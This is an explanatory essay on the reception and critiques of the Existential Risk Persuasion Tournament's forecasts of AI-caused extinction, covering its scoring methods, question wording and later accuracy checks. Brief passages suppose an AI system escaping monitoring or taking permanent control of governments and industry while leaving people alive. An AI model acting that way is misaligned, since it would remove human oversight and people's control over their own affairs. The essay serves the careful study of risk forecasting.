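# Critiques and reception of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's estimates of AI extinction

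## What the tournament found and how readers first responded

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting contest about disasters that could kill much or all of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them, ran it from June to October 2022 and published the results in July 2023. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that artificial intelligence would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave a 3% chance. Debate about the tournament has centred on these two estimates. Many readers held estimates far from both and had to decide whether the tournament gave them a reason to change their minds.

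### How the tournament worked

Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolve within about two years. The XPT had 89 of them. The other 80 participants were domain experts, whom FRI chose for their knowledge of a particular risk, such as AI or nuclear war, or of existential risk in general. (Some accounts swap the two counts, among them the forum post on the AI results that Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI.)

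An expert in the tournament may know a great deal about AI but be poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they state don't match how often such events happen. A superforecaster has shown good calibration on short-range questions but may never have read a paper on machine learning. Karger and colleagues (2023) write in *Forecasting existential risks*, the full report on the tournament, that they aimed to get high-quality forecasts of the coming century's risks by paying people for thoughtful forecasts, explanation and persuasion.

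Participants first wrote down their probabilities and reasons alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. FRI next merged these into mixed teams, and in the last stage each team read what another team had written and could revise its forecasts once more. The tournament had 59 questions, many with separate answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Because long-range forecasts couldn't be checked in time to award prizes, FRI rewarded them by how well participants predicted one another's answers, a method it calls reciprocal scoring.

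The tournament defined extinction as the death of everyone or a fall in world population to below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table below gives the median forecasts for 2100. The expert column shows the medians of AI experts for the AI questions and of all domain experts for the questions about all causes combined.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
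|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the groups disagreed most about AI, measured in percentage points, and least about nuclear war. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

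The medians don't show how much forecasters within each group disagreed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report that the middle half of estimates ran from 0.25% to 12% for AI experts and from near zero to 1% for superforecasters. At least a quarter of the AI experts therefore gave a figure below the median superforecaster's, and the experts' disagreement with one another was wider than the gap between the two medians. The Forecasting Research Institute also published confidence intervals, which are narrow. For superforecasters on extinction from any cause, the upper end is only about twice the lower. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that these intervals estimate where the median of similar people would fall and don't measure how unsure each forecaster was.

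Participants could think AI extinction unlikely and still consider the risk a priority. When FRI asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Scott Alexander's reasons for not deferring

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published an early and much-discussed response, *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). The essay begins by noting that experts and superforecasters were supposed to reach a shared estimate through discussion, but neither side moved. Alexander had a personal stake in the disagreement, since his own probability of AI extinction was about 33%, eleven times the experts' median and nearly ninety times the superforecasters'.

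Someone in that position can usually discount the experts' answers, because experts may handle probability badly or have incentives to give a convenient answer. The XPT ruled out both objections. Half its participants had shown that they handle probability well, accurate forecasts earned money, and FRI combined the answers using a method it had chosen in advance. Alexander wrote that the study could have been designed to make him sweat.

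Even partial deference to the tournament can change an estimate a great deal. If he gave his own view and the AI experts' median equal weight and took the geometric mean of the odds, a common way to pool forecasts, his 33% would fall to about 11%. Pooled the same way with the superforecasters' median, it would fall to about 4%.

Alexander resisted, partly because he doubted that participants had absorbed the case for AI risk. He thought many of them had never met the arguments before, possibly including some of the "AI experts", who might work on something like robot arms. He also thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside many other questions, was too little time to absorb them. He drew on the account of Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most of the others. McCluskey found that many fellow participants attributed recent progress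 to the same hype that had disappointed people before, and that one thought it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand causality.

Zvi Mowshowitz took this line further in *AI #21* (2023), an issue of his newsletter on AI. He concluded that the process had failed to produce serious engagement and that readers should update their probabilities "essentially not at all". His best evidence is a tension between the superforecasters' answers. They gave artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can, about a 75% chance of arriving by 2100, yet their other forecasts seemed to describe a world in which little had changed. He found no question on the size of the economy in 2100, but the XPT did ask whether yearly economic growth would exceed 15% by 2100. The answers support his point, since the median superforecaster gave this a 2.75% chance and the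 median domain expert gave it 25%.

That is a real difficulty for the superforecasters, though perhaps a smaller one than Mowshowitz suggests. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was to judge whether AGI had arrived or, if he was unavailable, a panel who knew his work would. Whether or not it is sensible, a forecaster could consistently expect such a panel to say yes to an impressive system and still doubt that the system would transform the economy.

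Two replies also indicate that sceptics had not simply missed the point. One superforecaster with a doctorate in machine learning argued in detail to Alexander that killing every human is very hard, that societies adopt technology slowly, and that the argument for doom assumes both malice and coordination. The participant whom McCluskey had tried to help with causality also replied, and his answer shows that he understood the argument but assigned different probabilities. He listed a dozen things that would have to happen, from the development of AGI through robotics and cheap energy to a failure of monitoring, and observed that the gap between the two camps could be explained by whether one gives each step 70% or 90%. Twelve steps at 90% multiply to 28%, and twelve at 70% to 1.4%. One can object that the steps are far from independent, since a system capable enough to pass the early ones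 might find the later ones easy. He conceded that some might become more likely once others had occurred.

Alexander's complaint about timing is harder to dismiss. Participants made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT, and some forecasts had already proved wrong by the time he wrote. Superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, but GPT-4 cost $63 million, according to a leak. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two groups about equally accurate overall on a much larger set of 38 questions. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Alexander tried a rough correction for timing. The estimate for an AI catastrophe on the public forecasting site Metaculus had risen from 6% to 15% since the summer of 2022. If the superforecasters moved by the same factor, their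 figure would rise from about 2% to about 5%. Timing could therefore explain part of the gap between his estimate and theirs, but far from all of it.

His last argument was that following the example of the participants he was supposed to defer to would mean not updating. Each group had learned that the other disagreed by a factor of about ten, and each kept its estimate.

### Pilots and stock pickers

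Readers arguing about the essay repeatedly used two analogies. In one, an aeroplane passenger proposes to fly the plane himself because he thinks pilots are out of touch, and he should obviously sit down. In the other, a professional stock picker knows far more about companies than his viewers do, but nobody owes him deference because his picks do no better than chance.

The two cases differ in feedback. Airlines complete tens of millions of flights a year, it is clear whether each landing succeeded, and pilots who can't land lose their jobs. From this, one reader drew the rule of thumb that we should trust people who do something successfully several times a day, where anyone can check the result, and by that rule nobody is an expert on extinction.

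The stock picker is also an imperfect comparison. Stock pickers fail because other traders act on any good idea until the price absorbs it, and nothing similar happens to forecasts of human extinction. Superforecasters have beaten other people in contests with real outcomes, but their accuracy has been tested only about two years ahead. FRI acknowledges in its write-up with Hadshar that there is little evidence that this accuracy carries over to technical subjects such as AI or to unprecedented events. It still makes sense to prefer superforecasters' judgment to a random person's, but their confidence should count for less on this question than on the kinds of questions where they have been tested.

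On this view, some deference to the tournament's forecasters is still warranted. A reader who has thought about AI risk for years need not defer to them completely, as a passenger does to a pilot, but he hasn't shown that he forecasts better than they do, because no one has scored his forecasts about 2100 or theirs.

### What the refusal to update is evidence of

This bears on Alexander's claim that the participants' conduct justifies his own. Another person's estimate should change yours to the extent that they would be more likely to give it if it were near the truth than if it were not. A group that hears the other side's figure and keeps its own estimate is treating that figure as nearly uninformative. If the experts' 3% did carry information, the superforecasters were wrong to ignore it, and their example is a bad one to follow. The same goes for the experts if the superforecasters'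 0.38% carried information. Both groups were right to keep their estimates only if neither figure carried much information, and in that case the tournament gives Alexander neither a reason to lower his estimate nor support for it.

Neither group acted as if 33% were reasonable. The superforecasters, at 0.38%, and the experts, at 3%, declined to adopt each other's estimates. Both medians also stayed well below the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of 10% for existential catastrophe from AI over the next century, which was in the organisers' background material. Alexander can fairly say that the participants did not treat each other as authorities, and that nobody else is obliged to treat them as authorities automatically. But he cannot conclude from this that their forecasts are no evidence against a much higher number.

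A more mundane explanation for the failure to update is that people stopped trying. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning, and another doubted that comment threads could carry such complex discussions. If participants didn't update because they were tired, their failure to do so isn't evidence about whom they trusted. But fatigue can't fully explain the result. FRI later brought together a smaller group of sceptical and concerned participants to talk about AI alone, and its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither side moved substantially towards the other.

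Alexander also considered a compromise in which he would act publicly on the outside view, the estimate that the experts and forecasters support, while privately keeping an inside view based on his own reading of the arguments. This is attractive because if everyone reports only the consensus, the consensus reinforces itself and nobody can learn from independent judgements. It leaves open which of the two estimates should guide a person's decisions about career or money.

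### Trusting none of the aggregates

Some readers later stopped relying on any published forecasts of existential risk, including the XPT's. One of them, who believes Metaculus on most subjects, could not find a figure to adopt on this one. Metaculus gave human extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.3%, while another set of its questions implied a 12% chance that more than 95% of humanity would die. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, but a 10% chance that a failure to control AI would cause the same outcome, even though the first event includes the second. This reader concluded that he trusted his own estimates more than any of these, and put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 50%.

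The survey result is plainly incoherent. The Metaculus result is less clearly so, because a forecaster can consistently think that a collapse would usually leave survivors. His 50% also covers more than the XPT's question did, since it includes outcomes in which people survive but civilisation permanently loses its potential. The larger problem is that his complaints apply to his own estimate too. If nobody gets feedback on forecasts about 2100, that weakens one person's estimate at least as much as it weakens a median, where individual errors can cancel. Rejecting every aggregate is a reason for wider uncertainty, but it is hard to see how it could be a reason for 50%.

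Readers still disagree about whether to defer to superforecasters. Critics point out that superforecasters have often underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. One defender concedes that this counts against them, but replies that private judgement is also less reliable on a subject where nobody can verify forecasts. People making practical decisions also still refer to the tournament. On 8 April 2026, a forum post titled *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety? I Ran the Numbers* linked to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. In the simplest calculation of that kind, the expected value is proportional to the probability of extinction, so using Alexander's 33% instead of the superforecasters' 0.38% makes the work look almost ninety times as valuable.

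## Whether forecasts about 2100 can be rewarded and how wording changed them

The estimates of 0.38% and 3% deserve more weight if the people who gave them had a reason to get them right. Forecasting tournaments normally provide that reason through a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a payment, but the usual formulas don't work for human extinction.

### Why ordinary scoring fails

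Suppose a forecaster reports a probability q that humanity will die out by 2100. A common rule pays her 1 − q² if humanity survives and 1 − (1 − q)² if it doesn't. If she really believes the probability is p, her expected payment is

(1 − p)(1 − q²) + p(1 − (1 − q)²),

which is largest when q = p. A rule with this property is called proper, because it rewards stating one's true belief. If her belief is 10%, reporting 10% earns her 0.910 on average and reporting zero earns her 0.900.

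But nobody can collect the second payment. Without it, her expected payment is (1 − p)(1 − q²), which is highest at q = 0 unless she is certain of extinction. She should therefore report zero even if she thinks extinction is 90% likely. If she believes the risk is 10%, reporting 10% now earns her 0.891 on average, while reporting zero still earns 0.900.

Even if someone could pay a forecaster after extinction, a quadratic scoring rule would give her little reason to be precise about a small risk. Her expected loss from misreporting is the square of the difference between the probability she reports and the one she believes. If she believes 0.38% and reports 3%, she gives up an average of about 69 cents of a $1,000 prize.

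### Paying people to predict one another

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) set out the method behind the XPT's long-range prizes in *Reciprocal Scoring*. They propose splitting forecasters into two independent teams and paying each person according to the squared distance between her forecast and the other team's median. In an invented example, the prize is $100, less $5 for every squared percentage point of distance. If Anna forecasts a 4% chance of AI extinction by 2100 and the other team's median is 2%, she is two points away, so she loses $20 and receives $80. The organisers can pay her as soon as the tournament closes.

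Anna now has to guess what the other team will say. If she thinks its members are careful and trying to get the answer right, the best way to predict their answer is to work out the right answer herself. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can win with answers that took little work. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win only if their answers match. They can all win by answering zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. To rule out the low-effort answers, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one forecaster is known to always work carefully,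 and that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number.

In the paper's formal model, each forecaster's research gives her a noisy but unbiased signal of the truth. That signal is her best estimate of both the truth and the average answer, so she submits it. But if everyone's research were off by the same amount, each forecaster would be just as close to the average and earn just as much, so the method can't detect an error that everyone shares.

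A forecaster also has no reason to use a fact that she expects the other team to miss. The proposed remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. This is more reassuring when the knowledge is in an obscure article than when it is an understanding of machine learning that takes years to acquire.

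### What the experiments validated

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions that would resolve within a month, on subjects such as Covid cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. One group competed for prizes based on the outcomes. The reciprocal scoring group competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win only by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the outcome group, −0.52 for the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 for the control group. The reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the outcome group on a second measure, which also took account of the ranges people gave.

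This is decent evidence that predicting good forecasters' answers can motivate people as well as predicting events does. However, the superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so the answers people were trying to predict were linked to those outcomes. Answers to a question about 2100 have no such link. Also, none of the ten questions asked for the probability of a rare event.

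A second study came closer to the intended use. Two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83. In early August 2020, their pooled forecast of total deaths for the year was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. So forecasters can agree about which policies work best and still be far wrong about the number of deaths. In a survey afterwards, seven of 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported estimates that differed from their exact beliefs, though usually not by much.

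The main argument for using the method on existential risk is that forecasters would otherwise get no feedback. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) presents it as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores where outcomes arrive too slowly. There is some evidence that people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also good at short-range forecasting, but whether they are better at forecasting the distant future is unknown.

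Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described how the XPT rewarded answers to its long-range risk questions in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *#200*). Participants gave their own belief and predicted both what superforecasters would say and what experts would say. FRI paid for accuracy only on the two predictions, but its report mainly uses the unpaid beliefs. The well-known figures of 0.38% and 3% are therefore closer to careful survey answers than to incentivised forecasts. Participants did have other reasons to think hard, including prizes for useful explanations, and predicting others' answers presumably made them consider the question. But the experiment with 1,284 people provides little evidence about unrewarded beliefs.

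### The objection from focal points

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that reciprocal scoring has worked in some settings. They argue that it depends on more effort making forecasts more accurate and on forecasters having no easier way to predict one another. They doubt the first condition holds for AI extinction, because there is so little evidence that could change a forecaster's initial view. The second has become doubtful since the XPT published its medians of 0.38% and 3%. A participant in a future tournament can look these up, adjust them slightly for recent news and expect others to do the same. Forecasts might then converge without anyone having learned anything about AI.

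The published medians are a good reason to distrust agreement in a later tournament, but they can't explain the 2022 results because they didn't exist yet. The doubt about effort does apply to 2022. If two groups can study the same question for months and still differ by a factor of eight, a forecaster has little reason to expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise another problem with proper scoring rules, which arises when a forecaster is very unsure. If she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, any proper scoring rule rewards her for reporting the mean, about 3.4%, although her middle estimate is 0.1%. The mean is the right number for placing a bet, but it could mislead a reader who takes the forecast as a typical guess. If some participants gave the mean and others gave their middle estimate, some of their disagreement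 would be about what a probability is supposed to summarise.

### Better at predicting people

Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts.

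Some readers see this as a reason to trust the lower estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which needed an estimate of catastrophic risk for an economic model, gives it as one of three reasons to think the superforecasters are more likely to be right. The other two are signs of a pessimistic bias among people with high estimates and scant evidence on track records.

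The inference is weaker than it looks. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may have scored better simply because they know how their colleagues think.

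That doesn't explain why the pattern also held within each group, but people's tendency to assume that others think as they do might. Participants who were very worried about AI overestimated other people's forecasts of the risk. A squared-distance rule penalizes this mistake far more in worried people than in relaxed ones. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and assumes that the experts agree misses their forecast of 3% by 2.9 points. Someone who puts it at 30% and makes the same assumption misses by 27 points. The second penalty is about 87 times as large, though neither error is evidence about AI.

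In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, a later check of the XPT's short-range questions, accuracy had no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. The more accurate forecasters therefore did not tend to give lower estimates, even though good predictors of people tend to be good forecasters and gave low estimates themselves.

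### Percentages and odds

A separate worry is that the answers depended on how FRI asked. It put some of the same questions to several hundred members of the public, whose median was 5% for extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The AI figure lies between the superforecasters' and the AI experts'. FRI then asked again, this time for odds of the form "1 in x", and showed people examples of low-probability events and their odds. The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

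The Forecasting Research Institute had changed the format and the examples together, and commenters on its announcement disagreed about which was responsible for the change in answers. One attributed it to the format, arguing that people see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections, so 0.1% feels low and 1 in 1,000 feels high, though they are equal. Another expected a list of very rare events to lower answers more than the format did, and offered a small bet on it. To separate the two effects, he proposed showing one group percentages with some very rare examples, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of death by lightning, and another group odds with only common examples, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die.

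Later work by FRI suggests that the examples influenced at least some respondents' answers. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that FRI had removed the lowest examples from the list and that several people then chose the lowest number still on it. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything FRI had shown them. If so, 1 in 15 million doesn't measure their belief, and the earlier 5% may not either. Karger also recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at around 15%.

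It isn't clear how much of this applies to the tournament. An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, thought the format would affect participants less than the public, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The commenter who had blamed the format agreed but asked how much less. If a change of format lowered superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000, the employee could still be right, but the estimates would change greatly. Even a tenfold shift would be larger than the gap between the two groups' medians. As of September 2024, FRI had not compared the formats on either group.

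Participants had also seen other people's numbers before giving their own. The briefing material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. One reader suspected that experts were reluctant to stray far from 5%, which appears four times. A participant who put the chance of AI extinction at 22% similarly suggested that people treated Toby Ord's 10% as the alarmist position and didn't want to exceed it.

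Anchoring of this kind could have affected the experts, but it doesn't explain the superforecasters, who had the same list and settled at less than a tenth of 5%. It also doesn't fit well with the fall in the experts' median for AI extinction from 6% to 3%. An earlier estimate is also evidence, so giving it some weight wasn't necessarily a mistake unless the seven sources shared a bias, which is possible because several came from the same intellectual community.

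FRI has since looked for better ways of asking. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) set out plans to check whether skilled forecasters can make consistent judgements about tiny probabilities, and whether those judgements are accurate in simulated worlds where the right answer is known. Another idea, which Karger tried in the interview, was to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one. Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she revised her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true value of about 1 in 50,000. The comparison raised her estimate and made it more accurate, so reference values don't always lower answers.

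One conversation is weak evidence, but early results from a larger experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, with a few hundred people, also indicated that some ways of asking about low probabilities give more accurate answers than others. Karger did not yet know whether this would hold up. Such experiments have to use events with known frequencies, such as deaths by lightning. Karger acknowledged that moving from these to AI extinction, which has no base rate, is hard, and suggested doing so gradually, with questions such as the risk of death by lightning in 50 years' time.

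### What a question about extinction leaves out

Forecasters may also have had different outcomes in mind. A disaster would have to kill 99.99994% of today's roughly 8 billion people to bring the population below the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000. A reader of FRI's plans suspected that many participants were imagining losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave 80 million to 800,000 survivors. He suggested asking about several intermediate levels of loss. If he is right, the published figures overstate the risk of extinction as the tournament defined it.

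Critics who worry about AI usually make the opposite complaint, that the definition is too narrow. The superforecasters argued that killing everyone is very hard, largely because some people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. This is a reasonable argument against extinction, but it doesn't show that humans would stay in charge. An AI system could take permanent control of the world's governments and industry while leaving most people alive, and the tournament would count that as survival.

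One commenter asked why a tournament named after existential risk had left out permanent loss of control, and was told, plausibly, that deaths are easier to define. A takeover with few deaths would count as neither extinction nor catastrophe, so an estimate that included loss of control could be higher than the figures for both, rather than between them as the commenter assumed.

In a follow-up study, FRI asked sceptical and concerned participants about a wider set of outcomes, which included extinction caused by AI and cases in which AI led to both a fall of at least 50% in population and a large drop in wellbeing. A takeover that killed few people would still not count. The concerned group put the chance of such an outcome within the next 1,000 years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. These estimates are far closer than the two groups' estimates for this century, but FRI had extended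 the deadline as well as widening the outcome, so the comparison can't show how much the definition matters.

Another commenter would have asked when humans would lose control, because he doubted that anyone could predict what would follow. If humans lost control in 2080 and died out in 2120, the correct answer to the tournament's question about extinction by 2100 would be no, even though extinction might have become inevitable in 2080.

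## What past accuracy shows about rare and distant events

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, but a reader deciding whom to believe about extinction could trust whoever did better on forecasts that have already resolved. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept this reasoning for geopolitics but reject it for AI extinction, because nothing similar has happened before, the event may be very improbable, and the outcome won't be known for decades.

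### Whether skill carries over

Forecasters usually start from a reference class, a set of past events resembling the one they are forecasting. A car insurer has records of many similar drivers, and its estimate might shift by 20% if it used a different set. Political events are harder to forecast this way, but it can still be done. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research led to the term "superforecaster", points out that a Greek exit from the euro had no precedent in 2015, yet forecasters could treat it as a failed negotiation or as a state leaving an international agreement. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps estimate whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

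Without a reference class, it is also hard to judge the forecaster. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, you wouldn't believe her, because forecasting elections is too unlike predicting aliens. Superforecasters' records seem more relevant to AI extinction than that. Whether AI kills everyone depends partly on how governments regulate it and how armies respond, and one reader of the XPT's results argued that superforecasters understand such things better than AI experts do. Another reader had already pointed out that most people have a passable understanding of politics from years of news and books, but not of AI. Some of superforecasters' skill probably carries over to AI extinction, but nobody has measured how much.

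The XPT's long horizon is a further problem, since it asked about events up to 78 years away. According to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), Tetlock's earlier study of political experts used questions that resolved in one, three or five years. Even on these questions, the experts struggled to outperform people from other fields or simple extrapolation from base rates, meaning how often such things had happened before. Three months before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock themselves wrote that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-range substitutes are hard to find.

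If AI hasn't wiped out humanity by 2100, that will be almost no evidence for the superforecasters' estimate over the AI experts'. The median superforecaster gave that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the median expert gave it 97%, so the first figure is only 1.03 times the second.

### How many questions would expose an exaggerator

Narayanan and Kapoor make an argument about tail events, those with a probability below about 1%. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F reports it, while G never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Because the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G disagree on only about one question in a hundred.

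F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F and G must each make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score. This score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses squared error, each must make about a trillion forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a systematic tendency to overestimate tail risks is "empirically undetectable".

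These figures assume that F and G answer different questions. Even a perfect forecaster scores worse on coin flips than on near-certainties, so if each forecaster gets a separate set, chance differences in difficulty far outweigh F's tiny advantage. But participants in the XPT answered a common set of questions. If F and G do the same, their scores are identical on 99 questions in 100, and the differences in difficulty cancel out.

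A rough calculation, which is not Narayanan and Kapoor's, shows how much difference this makes. Let ε be G's floor of 0.01. When an event's true probability p is below ε, F's expected advantage in log score is about

p ln(p/ε) + ε − p.

Averaged over all questions, including the 99% on which the two agree, F's expected lead is ε²/4, or 0.000025. The variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4. After N questions, F's expected lead is therefore Nε²/4, with a standard deviation of about the square root of that number. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is about 1.64 standard deviations, which happens when N is about 2.7 × 4/ε², or 108,000.

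So roughly 100,000 questions are enough, about 1,000 of them on tail events. The same reasoning applied to the Brier score gives about 80,000 questions, compared with a trillion in Narayanan and Kapoor's version.

Cruder exaggeration would be detected sooner. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of that would be only one in twenty.

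Researchers could in principle detect overestimation of tail events, but not with the XPT's data, which so far contain 38 resolved questions. An analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms found good calibration overall but systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). AI could also supply the volume of forecasts needed, since a program, unlike a person, can answer 100,000 questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI forecasters are now statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on FRI's standard test.

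The objection about reference classes still applies. A forecaster who did well on a thousand unlikely coups, earthquakes and bankruptcies would have shown that he can tell 0.1% from 1% for those kinds of events. It would be reasonable to trust his small probabilities more than a stranger's, but we would still be guessing if we assumed he could make that distinction for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

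### A reply from Metaculus

In a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, a Metaculus product manager who had previously worked at FRI argued that people have to plan for many risks, such as nuclear escalation, that lack a good reference class, and that probabilities help them say what they expect and notice when it changes. Metaculus's forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 stood at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 45% in late January. It jumped to 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February.

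The example shows that a changing forecast can be useful even for an unusual event. But those forecasters received news about troops and diplomacy every day and found out within three months whether they were right, whereas people forecasting extinction by 2100 have neither daily news of that kind nor a quick result.

Another example in the reply shows how easily estimates of tiny probabilities go wrong. A hypothetical person puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a disruptive cyberattack that he considers 1% likely. These numbers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of an attack that would leave the risk at one in a thousand already makes the risk at least one in 100,000.

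The reply's most useful suggestion is to track who keeps getting shorter-range questions about AI wrong. Someone who is surprised by AI progress every year is a poor judge of whether the field is all hype. The XPT included shorter-range questions about AI, and some now have answers.

### The first 38 answers

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 forecasts, out of 172, whose outcomes were known. They covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

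Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. But the typical participant failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm.

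The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which then didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no change will also predict that humanity survives, and that prediction will be correct until humanity goes extinct. The rule's success on these questions is therefore no reason to adopt its answer on extinction.

The lack of correlation between accuracy and beliefs about risk rules out a strong link in either direction, but not a weak one. With at most 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 could easily go undetected, and 38 questions measure each person's skill imprecisely. Neither side can cite the XPT to show that good forecasters agree with its view.

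### How much the surprises about AI count for

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but on AI both groups underestimated progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on four AI questions, and the ratio of the experts' probability to the superforecasters'. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of exam questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

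| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Each ratio is a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an outcome favours one forecaster's view of the world over another's. If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65. Someone who started with even odds on which group understood AI progress better would then be more than 98% sure it was the experts.

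But the outcomes are far from independent. All four depended on how quickly language models improved after 2022, and anyone who had foreseen that improvement would have done well on all of them. If the four outcomes count as one piece of evidence, the ratio is only about 2 to 4, and the same person would be between 67% and 80% sure. This lower range seems closer to the truth. It still favours the experts, but a few questions in another area could cancel their lead.

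Both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute found that machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their greater accuracy on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology in their own field.

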